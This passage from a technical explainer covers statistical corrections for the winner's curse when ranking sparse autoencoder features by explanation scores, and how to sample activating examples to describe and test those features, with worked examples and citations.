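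Such features make up only about 1% of each SAE, but in the worst-affected models they fill the top of the ranking. Across all features, though, more damaging ones were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. Someone who checked only the overall correlation would miss the failure among the top 50, which are the features researchers are most likely to choose.

Not every model has this problem. In two Gemma 2 models, where a single direction was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. In the affected models, the researchers largely fixed the problem by removing v from the data before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. This raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share among all SAE features stayed at 44–68%, so the fix mainly changed which features reached the top.

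## How can estimates for selected features be corrected?

Statisticians have several ways to correct for the winner's curse, most of them developed for problems such as choosing the best of several treatments. A researcher can split the data, shrink the scores, adjust for how the feature was selected, or repeat the test. Interpretability researchers already split data and repeat tests, but nobody seems to have applied shrinkage or selection adjustments to explanation scores.

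An invented example shows what each correction would do. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features whose long-run average scores, q, follow a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.03. Each test adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.04. Variances add, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The feature with the highest observed score will typically score about 0.89, but its q will be only about 0.77 on average.

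### Splitting the data

The simplest correction is to choose features on one set of examples and estimate their scores on another. Any step that could favour a feature, including writing its description and choosing between wordings, has to use only the first set. Luck on the first set then can't affect the final estimate.

Hiding the test examples from the explainer, as OpenAI did, is enough to test one description. But if researchers then rank neurons by the resulting scores and keep the best, they have also used those examples for selection, so they need a third set to estimate how well the descriptions fit the selected neurons.

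Splitting the examples makes the estimates less precise and the chosen feature worse on average. With half the examples in each set, the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.04 to 0.057. The best feature on the first half would score about 0.95 there and have an average q of 0.754, compared with 0.769 for a feature chosen on all the examples, so its advantage over an average feature is 22% smaller. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites. Using only half the data to choose a site reduced the average effect at the chosen site by more than 25%.

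Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026, *Valuing Winners*). But selection may pick different features in each half, and the average then describes the selection method rather than any one feature.

Features are easier to retest than job-training sites because new text is plentiful. If 10,000 features get 100 judgements each, the first round takes a million judgements. Retesting the top ten with 1,000 new judgements each adds only 1% to that total, and gives a standard error of about 0.013 for an accuracy near 0.77. Rare features are harder to retest. If a feature is active on one token in a million, finding 500 active examples would take about 500 million tokens of new text.

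*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its data to train SAEs on two Pythia models and 20% to match each feature with the next token most over-represented among its activations. It used the last 20% to test whether removing the feature harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. Among 405 of the most strongly matched features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Because the removal test used separate data, luck in the matching can't have helped features pass. However, the 45% isn't a corrected matching score, since the two tests measure different things, and some features may have failed because the removal test wasn't sensitive enough.

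*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* describes a form of cross-fitting in which the researchers split the prompts into five parts, chose features on four, suppressed them on the fifth, and averaged the results over the five possible arrangements. On the held-out prompts, suppressing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output changed the output more than suppressing features chosen by correlation.

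### Shrinking scores towards the average

Shrinkage keeps all the data together and moves every score towards the group average. As before, a feature's score is s = q + e. Let q have mean m and variance τ², and let the error e have mean zero and variance σ². If q and e are normal and independent, the expected value of q rises in a straight line with s, and the slope of that line is Cov(q, s) / Var(s). The covariance is τ², because e is unrelated to q, and the variance of s is τ² + σ². So

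E[q | s] = m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

In the example, the last factor is 0.0009/0.0025, or 0.36. The winner's score of 0.89 becomes 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.19, or about 0.77. The remaining variance is τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²), which gives a standard deviation of 0.024 and a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.82.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a shrunken estimate needs no further adjustment for selection if the model correctly describes how the true values and their estimates vary together. But they note that someone who tests a single product change many times and keeps only the successful experiments still has to adjust for selection. By the same reasoning, shrinkage can correct for choosing the best of 10,000 features, but not for testing one feature five times and reporting the highest score.

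The shrinkage factor, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is the intraclass correlation, which the previous section used to lower a detection score of 0.90 to about 0.70. The estimates by van der Ben and colleagues could therefore serve as shrinkage factors, provided that their repeated measurements varied everything that could have raised the feature's score by chance. Their correlation across rewordings of the description wouldn't be suitable, because it would lower the 0.90 only to 0.86, without correcting for the chance effect of the examples.

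Mudd and colleagues at Meta also tested shrinkage on 167 real experiments that had replications. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error of the uncorrected estimates by 12%, and a version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%. Selection was probably mild here, though, since the uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage.

### Tweedie's formula

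The normal model can be badly wrong. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing neighbourhoods with good prospects for children, using data from 50 US areas. Intervals from normal shrinkage contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some areas and just over 80% in others.

Tweedie's formula doesn't assume any particular distribution for q. Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, according to *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014). *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines how to use the formula to correct the largest of many estimates.

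Let f(s) be the density of all the observed scores, which is the curve their histogram would follow if there were unlimited features. Features with a given q contribute a normal curve centred on q with variance σ². The slope of that curve at s is its height times (q − s)/σ². Adding up the slopes for every q gives

f′(s) = f(s) × (E[q | s] − s) / σ²,

and rearranging gives

E[q | s] = s + σ² × f′(s)/f(s).

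The corrected estimate is the observed score plus the noise variance times f′(s)/f(s), the slope of the log density. Above the density's peak, higher scores are rarer, so this slope is negative and the correction lowers the score.

A histogram is enough for a rough calculation. In the example, about 146 features would score between 0.80 and 0.82, and about 56 between 0.82 and 0.84. The slope of the log density at 0.82 is then roughly

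(ln 56 − ln 146) / 0.02 ≈ −48.

Multiplying by the noise variance, 0.0016, gives −0.077, so a score of 0.82 becomes 0.74. The normal formula gives the same answer because q is normal in this example.

Tweedie's formula and the normal formula give different answers if a few features are much better than the rest. Suppose 2% of the features have an average q of 0.88 instead of 0.70, with the same spread as before. A feature that scores 0.89 then has a 96% chance of belonging to the better group. Tweedie's formula lowers its score only to 0.88, while the normal formula, fitted to the mean and variance of all the scores, lowers it to 0.79.

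The slope is hardest to estimate at the top, where there are few scores. In the original example, we would expect about five features between 0.86 and 0.88 and one between 0.88 and 0.90. Those counts would correct a score of 0.88 to 0.75, but one more feature in the higher bin would change the corrected score to 0.81. Statisticians usually fit a smooth curve to the whole histogram instead. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a version for genetic studies that starts from bins of equal width.

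Methods that learn the distribution from the data in this way are called empirical Bayes. The statistician Bradley Efron points out that they need many parallel problems to work well, and an SAE with thousands of features provides them.

The formula also needs the noise variance, which can't be determined from the histogram because a wide spread of scores could come from noise or from real differences between features. A researcher could estimate the variance by testing a random sample of features several times. The correction is sensitive to this variance. If the error in the example had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.04, the correction at 0.82 would be about 0.043 rather than 0.077.

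Some features' scores are noisier than others, often because there are fewer examples to test them on. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (Sugasawa and Zhao, 2026) extends the formula to unequal variances and to extra information about each unit, which for a feature could be how often it is active. Unequal noise can also change the ranking. With normal shrinkage, a feature that scores 0.86 with an error of 0.02 moves to 0.81 and overtakes the winner, which moved from 0.89 to 0.77.

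The standard version of Tweedie's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful if many features share the same judge and texts. Tan and colleagues show that if all the true values are equal and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the selection bias is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the bias.

One proposed method estimates the bias by resampling the data. For features, this would mean drawing test texts at random with replacement, recalculating every score, and recording how far the new top feature's score exceeds that same feature's original score. The average excess over many repeats is the amount to subtract from the original top feature's score. This method doesn't require normally distributed scores, and it preserves any correlation between scores that comes from shared texts.

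### Adjusting for the win

Conditional inference starts from the fact that the winner beat every other feature. Let x be the winner's score and y the runner-up's. Without selection, x would have a normal distribution around q. But this feature wins only if its score is above y, so Andrews and colleagues use the same normal distribution with everything below y cut off. The chance that a winning score would be higher than x is

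Φ((q − x)/σ) / Φ((q − y)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The corrected estimate is the value of q that makes this chance 50%. The 95% interval contains the values of q that put it between 2.5% and 97.5%.

The result depends heavily on the runner-up. For a winner that scores 0.89 with an error of 0.04, the formula gives:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
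|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| 0.889 | −0.22 | −5.0 to 0.88 |

When the top feature scores far above the second, the correction barely changes its estimate. A gap of 0.01 is about what we would expect between the top two of 10,000 features, and at that gap the interval is too wide to be much use. With a gap of 0.001, most of the interval lies outside the possible range of scores, 0 to 1.

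The intervals become so wide because a narrow win is compatible with almost any low value of q. A feature with a q of 0.5 would need an enormous error to beat 0.88, and if it did, its score would probably be only just above 0.88. The same is true of a feature with a q of 0.3, so the winning score hardly distinguishes between them. Either feature would almost never win, but the calculation is conditional on the win and doesn't account for how unlikely it was. Shrinkage avoids this problem by using the other scores, which show that such low values are rare. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that conditional intervals have infinite length on average.

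Andrews and colleagues limit the width with a hybrid method. They first calculate intervals wide enough to contain the true values of all the candidates at once with 99.5% confidence. They then do the conditional calculation assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its interval. With 10,000 independent features, this first interval extends about five standard errors each way, from 0.69 to 1.09. If the runner-up is at 0.88, the winner's final interval is about 0.69 to 0.95, compared with 0.30 to 0.95 under the conditional method alone. However, the 95% guarantee then holds on average across possible winners, rather than separately for each one.

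In the neighbourhood data, the average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one. The average estimated gain in children's later income rank fell from 12.25 points to 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional one.

Other methods are meant to shorten the intervals further. Zrnic and Fithian's method focuses on candidates that came close to winning and allows any pattern of dependence between errors, which would suit features scored by the same judge. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a little randomness to the selection, so that a candidate with a slightly lower score sometimes wins. In one simulation, the candidates they selected were nearly as good as the top-ranked ones, and standard conditional intervals were 496% longer than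 theirs. The randomness should do little harm when the best features are almost tied.

### Repeating the whole test

Scoring a selected feature on new examples removes the luck that came from the old ones, but the explainer may also have happened to write an unusually good description, or the judge may have scored it too high. A fuller repeat therefore uses new data, a new explainer and a new judge. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one judge, so their correlations don't reflect disagreement between judges.

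Someone with ten selected features could test each one with every combination of two new sets of examples, two explainers and two judges, for a total of 80 tests. Comparing results that differ in only one of these would show where any drop came from. The final averages should exclude the original scores, because selection inflated them. The results for all ten features should be reported, since leaving out those that did badly would bring back the winner's curse.

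A selected estimate can fall on replication because the true effect differs between the two studies, as well as because of selection. In the job-training trial, a centre in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 sites showed little effect. When the US government tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. The winner's curse explains little of this drop, because San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme's effect differed between the two studies. A similar result for a feature would be a reason to look for a difference between the corpora, explainers or judges.

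### When is a correction worth making?

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and compared several corrections. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner when the treatments were equally good or similar. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best. Corrections can also make estimates more variable, and the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary in these simulations.

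Thousands of features with similar scores are much more like the first case, so a researcher who publishes a winner's score or compares it with a cutoff should probably correct it. Someone who only wants to choose a feature may not need to. Berman and colleagues found that taking the highest uncorrected average was the best way to choose a treatment. When the scores are equally noisy, normal shrinkage doesn't change the order of the features.

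*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses a separate problem, choosing features that have a real relationship with some label. It adapts the knockoff method, which compares each feature with a synthetic copy that carries no extra information about the label. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features, but it doesn't correct the estimated strength of their relationships with the label.

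### Errors that survive a correction

Even a perfect split can fail if both estimates rely on the same faulty model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the amount increases from 0 to 0.9, then falls back to 0 as the amount reaches 1. A researcher fits a straight line through zero to unlimited data on evenly spread amounts and gets a slope of 0.95.

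The line fits well overall, with a mean squared error of about 0.03. But it predicts the largest benefit, 0.95, at an amount of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Fitting another line to a separate half of the data would give the same slope and appear to confirm the prediction.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated matching refugees to cities, using data in which no method could do better than random assignment. A standard evaluation based on a model's predictions still estimated employment gains of about 60%.

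Explanation scores can have a similar problem. A second test without near misses would again give "stop" a high score as a description of the "don't stop" neuron, even on new text. Choosing the highest-scoring descriptions tends to favour those that benefit from such gaps in the test. Shrinkage won't remove this error either, because the error is part of q.

The same limit applies when a test uses only the strongest examples. For the two-concept feature, all four corrections would leave the score of the description "A" high, because little of that score is due to luck.

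No formula can recover what a feature does on inputs that nobody sampled. If a test covers only the 0.2% of active inputs with the strongest activations, and a description fits 97% of those, the description could fit anywhere from about 0.2% to 99.99% of all active inputs.

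## How should examples be sampled to describe a feature?

A description can cover a feature's ordinary activity only if whoever writes or tests it sees some of that activity. Researchers in late 2026 still sample examples in different ways. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o describe and score a feature using only its strongest contexts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives its explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quartile of the activations. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests descriptions on five examples from each of four activation bands of equal width.

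### Four ways to draw 60 examples

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 inputs, and someone divides the range from zero to its highest activation into three bands of equal width. Suppose also that the concept proposed to explain the feature is common in the strongest band and rare in the weakest.

| Band | Active inputs | Inputs with the concept | Share with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
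| Middle | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Strongest | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,480 | 24.8% |

A researcher with time to read 60 examples could choose them in at least four ways. On average, the samples would look like this:

| Method | From the weakest, middle and strongest bands | Share of the 60 with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0, 0, 60 | 100% |
| 60 random active inputs | 54, 4.8, 1.2 | 24.8% |
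| Six from each tenth of the active inputs | 54, 4.8, 1.2 | 24.8% |
| 20 from each equal-width band | 20, 20, 20 | 60% |

The top 60 show the concept very clearly and give no hint that three-quarters of the active inputs lack it.

Randomly sampled active inputs show what a typical activation looks like, but they can miss rare, strong ones. A random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none from the strongest band. Random sampling takes almost no extra work to set up. A program can give each active input a random number as it searches and keep the 60 with the largest numbers, just as it would keep the 60 with the largest activations.

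Quantile bands hold equal numbers of inputs, so taking the same number from each gives nearly the same result as random sampling, but with some spread guaranteed. In this example, exactly six inputs always come from the strongest tenth, though there is still a 26% chance that all six miss the strongest 2%. Finding the quantiles usually takes a first pass through the data or a running estimate.

Equal-width bands are the best of the four for seeing how a feature's responses change with activation. But the sample greatly overrepresents strong activations, and the band edges depend on a single value, the highest activation found. For the two-concept feature from earlier sections, searching 100 times as much data would raise that value from about 20 to about 34. Each of four bands would then be 8.5 wide instead of 5, and some inputs would move to a lower band even though their activations hadn't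 changed.

High bands can also run short of examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* fills any gaps with further top-activating texts. It excludes these texts from the results for each band, but they still skew the whole test set towards strong activations.

### Weighting the bands

Dividing a population into groups and sampling from each is called stratified sampling. It can give a correct overall figure even if the groups contribute equal numbers of examples, as long as each group counts in proportion to its real size. If W is a band's share of the active inputs and p is the share of its examples that contain the concept, the overall estimate is

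W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.248.

The unweighted average of 20%, 60% and 100% is 60%, which is 2.4 times the correct value. Avoiding this mistake takes no extra reading, because a program can count the inputs in each band from the activations alone.

Weighting removes the bias but not the noise. With n examples from each band, the standard error of the overall estimate is

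√(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + W₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃).

For different ways of choosing 60 examples, the standard errors are:

| Examples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Six from each tenth of the active inputs | 5.3 points |
| 60 random active inputs | 5.6 points |
| 40, 10 and 10 from the three equal-width bands | 5.8 points |
| 20, 20 and 20 from the three equal-width bands | 8.1 points |

Equal allocation across the bands does worst because it draws only a third of the examples from the band that holds 90% of the inputs. That band accounts for about 99% of the variance in the estimate. Equal allocation would need about 127 examples to match the precision of 60 random inputs.

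Equal allocation is better for describing individual bands. Twenty examples from the middle band estimate its share with a standard error of 11 points, compared with about 22 for the five or so that a random sample would include. The 40, 10 and 10 split seems a good compromise because it guarantees some strong examples and loses very little overall precision.

### Do broader samples lead to better descriptions?

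Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI ran the most direct test of sampling methods in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They compared design choices on more than 500 features, and ran the sampling comparison on an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations, normally from 40 examples of 32 tokens each. The researchers used the examples with the highest activations, a random sample of all activating examples, or equal numbers from different activation quantiles.

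They then scored each description on 100 active examples, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 inactive ones. Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an embedding score. A small model turns the description and each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how well the similarity between the lists separates active from inactive texts. The median scores were:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
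|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions written from broader samples scored slightly higher on fuzzing and detection. The gain was similar to that from showing the explainer 40 examples instead of ten, which raised both medians by 0.03. Descriptions written from the top examples had the best embedding scores. They tend to be short and specific, which may make them easier to match to a text by overall similarity.

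Descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. The medians don't show this difference in the kinds of mistakes. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest examples wouldn't have revealed it.

EleutherAI had found much the same with GPT-2 in 2024, and suggested that an explainer should do better when its examples come from the same distribution as the test. Matching the test in this way is reasonable if the aim is to describe typical activations, because taking ten examples from each tenth counts every active input equally. The inactive half of the test is less convincing because it used random texts, which rarely expose a description that is too broad. The test may therefore have somewhat favoured the broader samples.

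The choice of examples can matter a lot for an individual feature. The explainer described one feature from its top examples as being about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and this description had a detection score of 0.74. It wrote a broader description from examples across the whole range, which also included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93.

For the other feature, the top examples produced the better description. From them, the explainer wrote that the feature responded to food, often leftovers. From random examples, it wrote something vague about words near prepositions and articles. The food description had a detection score of 0.89, while the vague one scored 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. With 100 texts of each kind, a score of 0.89 means that the judge matched the food description to at least 78 of the 100 active texts. The top examples were a good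 guide to this feature, and the explainer had missed the pattern in the random examples.

Strongly activating examples seem useful for thinking of a description, but are poor evidence of how often it applies. Mixing them with weaker ones, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, is a reasonable way to get both a clear pattern and its exceptions. Anyone who wants to estimate how many active inputs fit the description should then use a separate random or properly weighted sample.

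### Reading quantile samples at scale

Kim and colleagues used quantile sampling in *DECODE*, their system for checking automatic descriptions. They tested it on all 16,384 features of another Gemma 2 9B SAE, dividing each feature's activating examples from Neuronpedia into four quantiles and drawing five from each. Three interpretability researchers then sorted features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy" (no coherent pattern in the active examples).

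Each researcher gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. These figures are rough, because on a reference set of 233 features the classifier's labels had an average F1 across categories of only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the labels assigned by hand. The reference set was harder than average, because the system is designed to send people ambiguous features.

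Reading examples from across the range seems to have revealed problems that automatic scores missed. A rule based on scores and similarity thresholds, with no human judgement, classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained.

Nobody repeated the task with top examples, so this was not a test of quantile sampling. Only one of the three explainers definitely read the quantile samples, because the other two descriptions came ready-made from Neuronpedia. The quantiles were also calculated from the examples on Neuronpedia, so if that collection contains too many strong activations, the samples do too.

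The order in which people read the evidence may also matter. One researcher read the suggested descriptions before the examples. For one feature, they searched for the suggested concept "missing", found few matches and rejected the description. They later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. The same happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the examples first.

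### Several descriptions for one feature

A broader sample may show that a feature responds to several things, which a single sentence can't always cover. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, uses a language model to turn each into a vector, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts.

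OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but it received several descriptions, including ones about quantities and indefinite articles.

The sample still comes from the tail, but from a much larger part of it than a top-20 list does. For the two-concept feature with 10,000 active inputs, A makes up about 97% of the top 20 but only about 72% of the top 1%. A sample of 100 would therefore include about 28 examples of B, and clustering would have a good chance of finding both concepts, although A would still look like the main one. A fixed percentage also doesn't become less representative as someone searches more data.

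Kopf and colleagues take the top 1% of all excerpts, including those on which the feature is inactive. For a rare SAE feature, that 1% can include a large share of the excerpts on which it is active, or even all of them. If a feature is active on one token in 3,500 and its activations are independent, about 14% of 512-token excerpts contain an active token. The top 1% of all excerpts is then the top 7% of the active ones.

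To test a description, they had a language model write ten texts that fitted it, then compared the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more than a random one does, so a score of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the score for the best existing method they tested.

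| Features | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Existing single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one is unfair, because the best of five benefits from luck. With ten test texts each, the best of five useless descriptions of a neuron would score about 0.61 on average. The results for neurons, particularly 0.85, are well above that, so PRISM seems to find at least one good description for many of them. But on average its descriptions were no better than existing ones, and for SAE features even the best of five had no advantage.

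The test also can't show how much of a feature's activity the five descriptions cover together. In a separate check, Kopf and colleagues found that descriptions drawn from the top quarter of activations scored about as well as the originals, while those from lower quarters scored worse. Reporting what share of a random sample of active inputs fits each description, or none of them, would let readers tell a main concept from a rare one.

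### Choosing which examples people should label

Random sampling is inefficient when most inputs provide little information. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across 50,000 photographs. Paying three people to label every photograph would have cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labelling a small random sample would have been cheap but nearly useless for a rare concept, because the sample might contain no examples of it.

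They used importance sampling, which deliberately picks informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the goal is the average of some quantity h(x) over N inputs. A uniform sample picks each input with probability p(x) = 1/N. If the researcher instead picks it with probability q(x), the average of h over the population is approximately

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n inputs picked. An input with ten times its usual chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight, so the estimate is still right on average.

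The same principle applies to the weighted bands. With 20 examples from each of the three bands, each band makes up a third of the sample. An example from the weakest band gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ ⅓, or 2.7. Examples from the other two bands get weights of 0.24 and 0.06, and the weighted average of all 60 examples is again 24.8%.

Under the best q, each input's chance of selection is proportional to the size of h(x), so every sampled input contributes about the same amount after weighting. For a correlation, h(x) = a(x)c(x), where a is the activation and c is the concept label, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

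The labels are unknown until people look at the photographs, so Oikarinen and colleagues used estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They added a small constant to give every photograph some chance of selection. SigLIP's mistakes make the sampling less efficient but don't in principle bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels. Photographs that contain the concept but that SigLIP missed are a bigger problem in practice, because they are unlikely to be sampled and their large weight can distort the estimate when they are.

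This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error. The reduction appeared both in simulations and in a test with real raters, although that test used only five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. Sampling in proportion to the square of the standardised activation, which requires no SigLIP estimates, was less efficient but much better than uniform sampling.

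Importance sampling helps only if the inputs with large weights have little effect on the result, which wasn't the case in Bricken and colleagues' attempt, described earlier.

### When the raters make mistakes

The Amazon Mechanical Turk raters in this study were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 photographs show lizards and one person labels them all. At that error rate, we would expect about 44 correct lizard labels and 6,500 false ones.

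Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by treating each rating as evidence rather than as the answer. Let π be the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the photograph, and η the error rate. If s of m independent raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present as

π(1 − η)ˢηᵐ⁻ˢ / [π(1 − η)ˢηᵐ⁻ˢ + (1 − π)ηˢ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ˢ].

If η = 0.13, two yes ratings raise the probability that a photograph is an example to only 31% when π = 0.01, but to 98% when π = 0.5. A majority vote would treat the photograph as a certain example in both cases.

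The researchers tried setting π either to 0.01 for every photograph or to SigLIP's estimate. A value of 0.01 is probably too low for many of the selected photographs, since the sampling favours those likely to contain the concept. With SigLIP's estimate, they reached a similar error to the other ways of combining ratings at about a fifth of the cost.

Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. That study compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image models. Each description was tested on 90 photographs, with two raters per photograph. The linear method mentioned earlier, limited to one concept per neuron, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for the other three.

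Oikarinen and colleagues think the linear method scored highest because it was the only one fitted to the whole range of activations. This is plausible, but the method also uses SigLIP to write its descriptions, so using SigLIP's estimates to correct the ratings could favour it. With π fixed at 0.01, the linear method still came first for both models, but by only 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the uncertainty in the averages.

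### What do 20 matches out of 20 prove?

Suppose someone writes a description of a feature, then finds that it fits all 20 of the new active inputs they check. What this shows about the feature depends almost entirely on how they chose those inputs.

If the inputs are a random sample and a share e of all active inputs are exceptions, the chance of seeing no exceptions is (1 − e)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

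e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If 20 randomly sampled active inputs all match a feature's description, then with 95% confidence, at most about 14% of the feature's active inputs are exceptions. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 sampled inputs that all match, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

If the 20 are the strongest examples, they set no limit on exceptions among the rest.

If 20 random inputs from one band all fit the description, the 14% limit on exceptions applies only to that band. Suppose 20 from each of the three bands in the invented example had fitted. The limit for all active inputs would then be 12.5%, because the exceptions could all be in the weakest band, which holds 90% of the inputs but supplied only 20 of the 60 examples. If all 60 had instead been drawn at random from all active inputs, and all had fitted, the limit would be 4.9%.

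These limits assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who was wrong 13% of the time would report 20 matches out of 20 for a perfect description only about 6% of the time. The limits also assume that the inputs are independent, so it is safer to take at most one from each document.

### What to report

In July 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues published a checklist of what researchers should report with automatic explanation scores: the name, size and type of the corpus, the number of active examples and the method of selecting them, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The team suggests measuring stability by repeating the test with new random draws, and advises caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

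The checklist doesn't cover how common a feature's weak activations are or how many of them fit the description. Holland, Kumar and colleagues report similar information for medical data in *Glyph* (2026). They trained SAEs on a medical AI system's representations of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. For some features, they divided the activations into bins and plotted the number of patients in each bin and the share who later developed a disease, with a confidence interval. They also tested their findings on separate groups of patients, and 69% of 4,463 associations were replicated in the first of these groups.

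Studies also tend to leave out features that are rarely active. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring ten active examples removed 51% of their Apertus-8B features. In the Gemma SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, about 30% of features per layer were active at most 200 times in ten million tokens.

The list below combines established practice with items inferred from the sampling arguments. The example entries are for the invented feature with three bands.

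| Item | Example entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 10 million tokens of web text | Established; in the published checklist |
| Threshold for "active" | Above zero | Inferred |
| Firing rate | 10,000 active tokens, or one in 1,000 | Inferred |
| Share of active inputs in each band | 90%, 8% and 2% | Inferred; *Glyph* gives similar counts |
| Specificity, with an interval | 15 of 60 random active inputs, or 25% (95% interval 16% to 37%) | Inferred; some studies measure specificity, but often without an interval |
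| Sensitivity | Active on 45 of 50 new texts containing the concept | Inferred as a standard item; several studies measure it |
| Held-out inputs | Description written from one set of documents and tested on another | Established |
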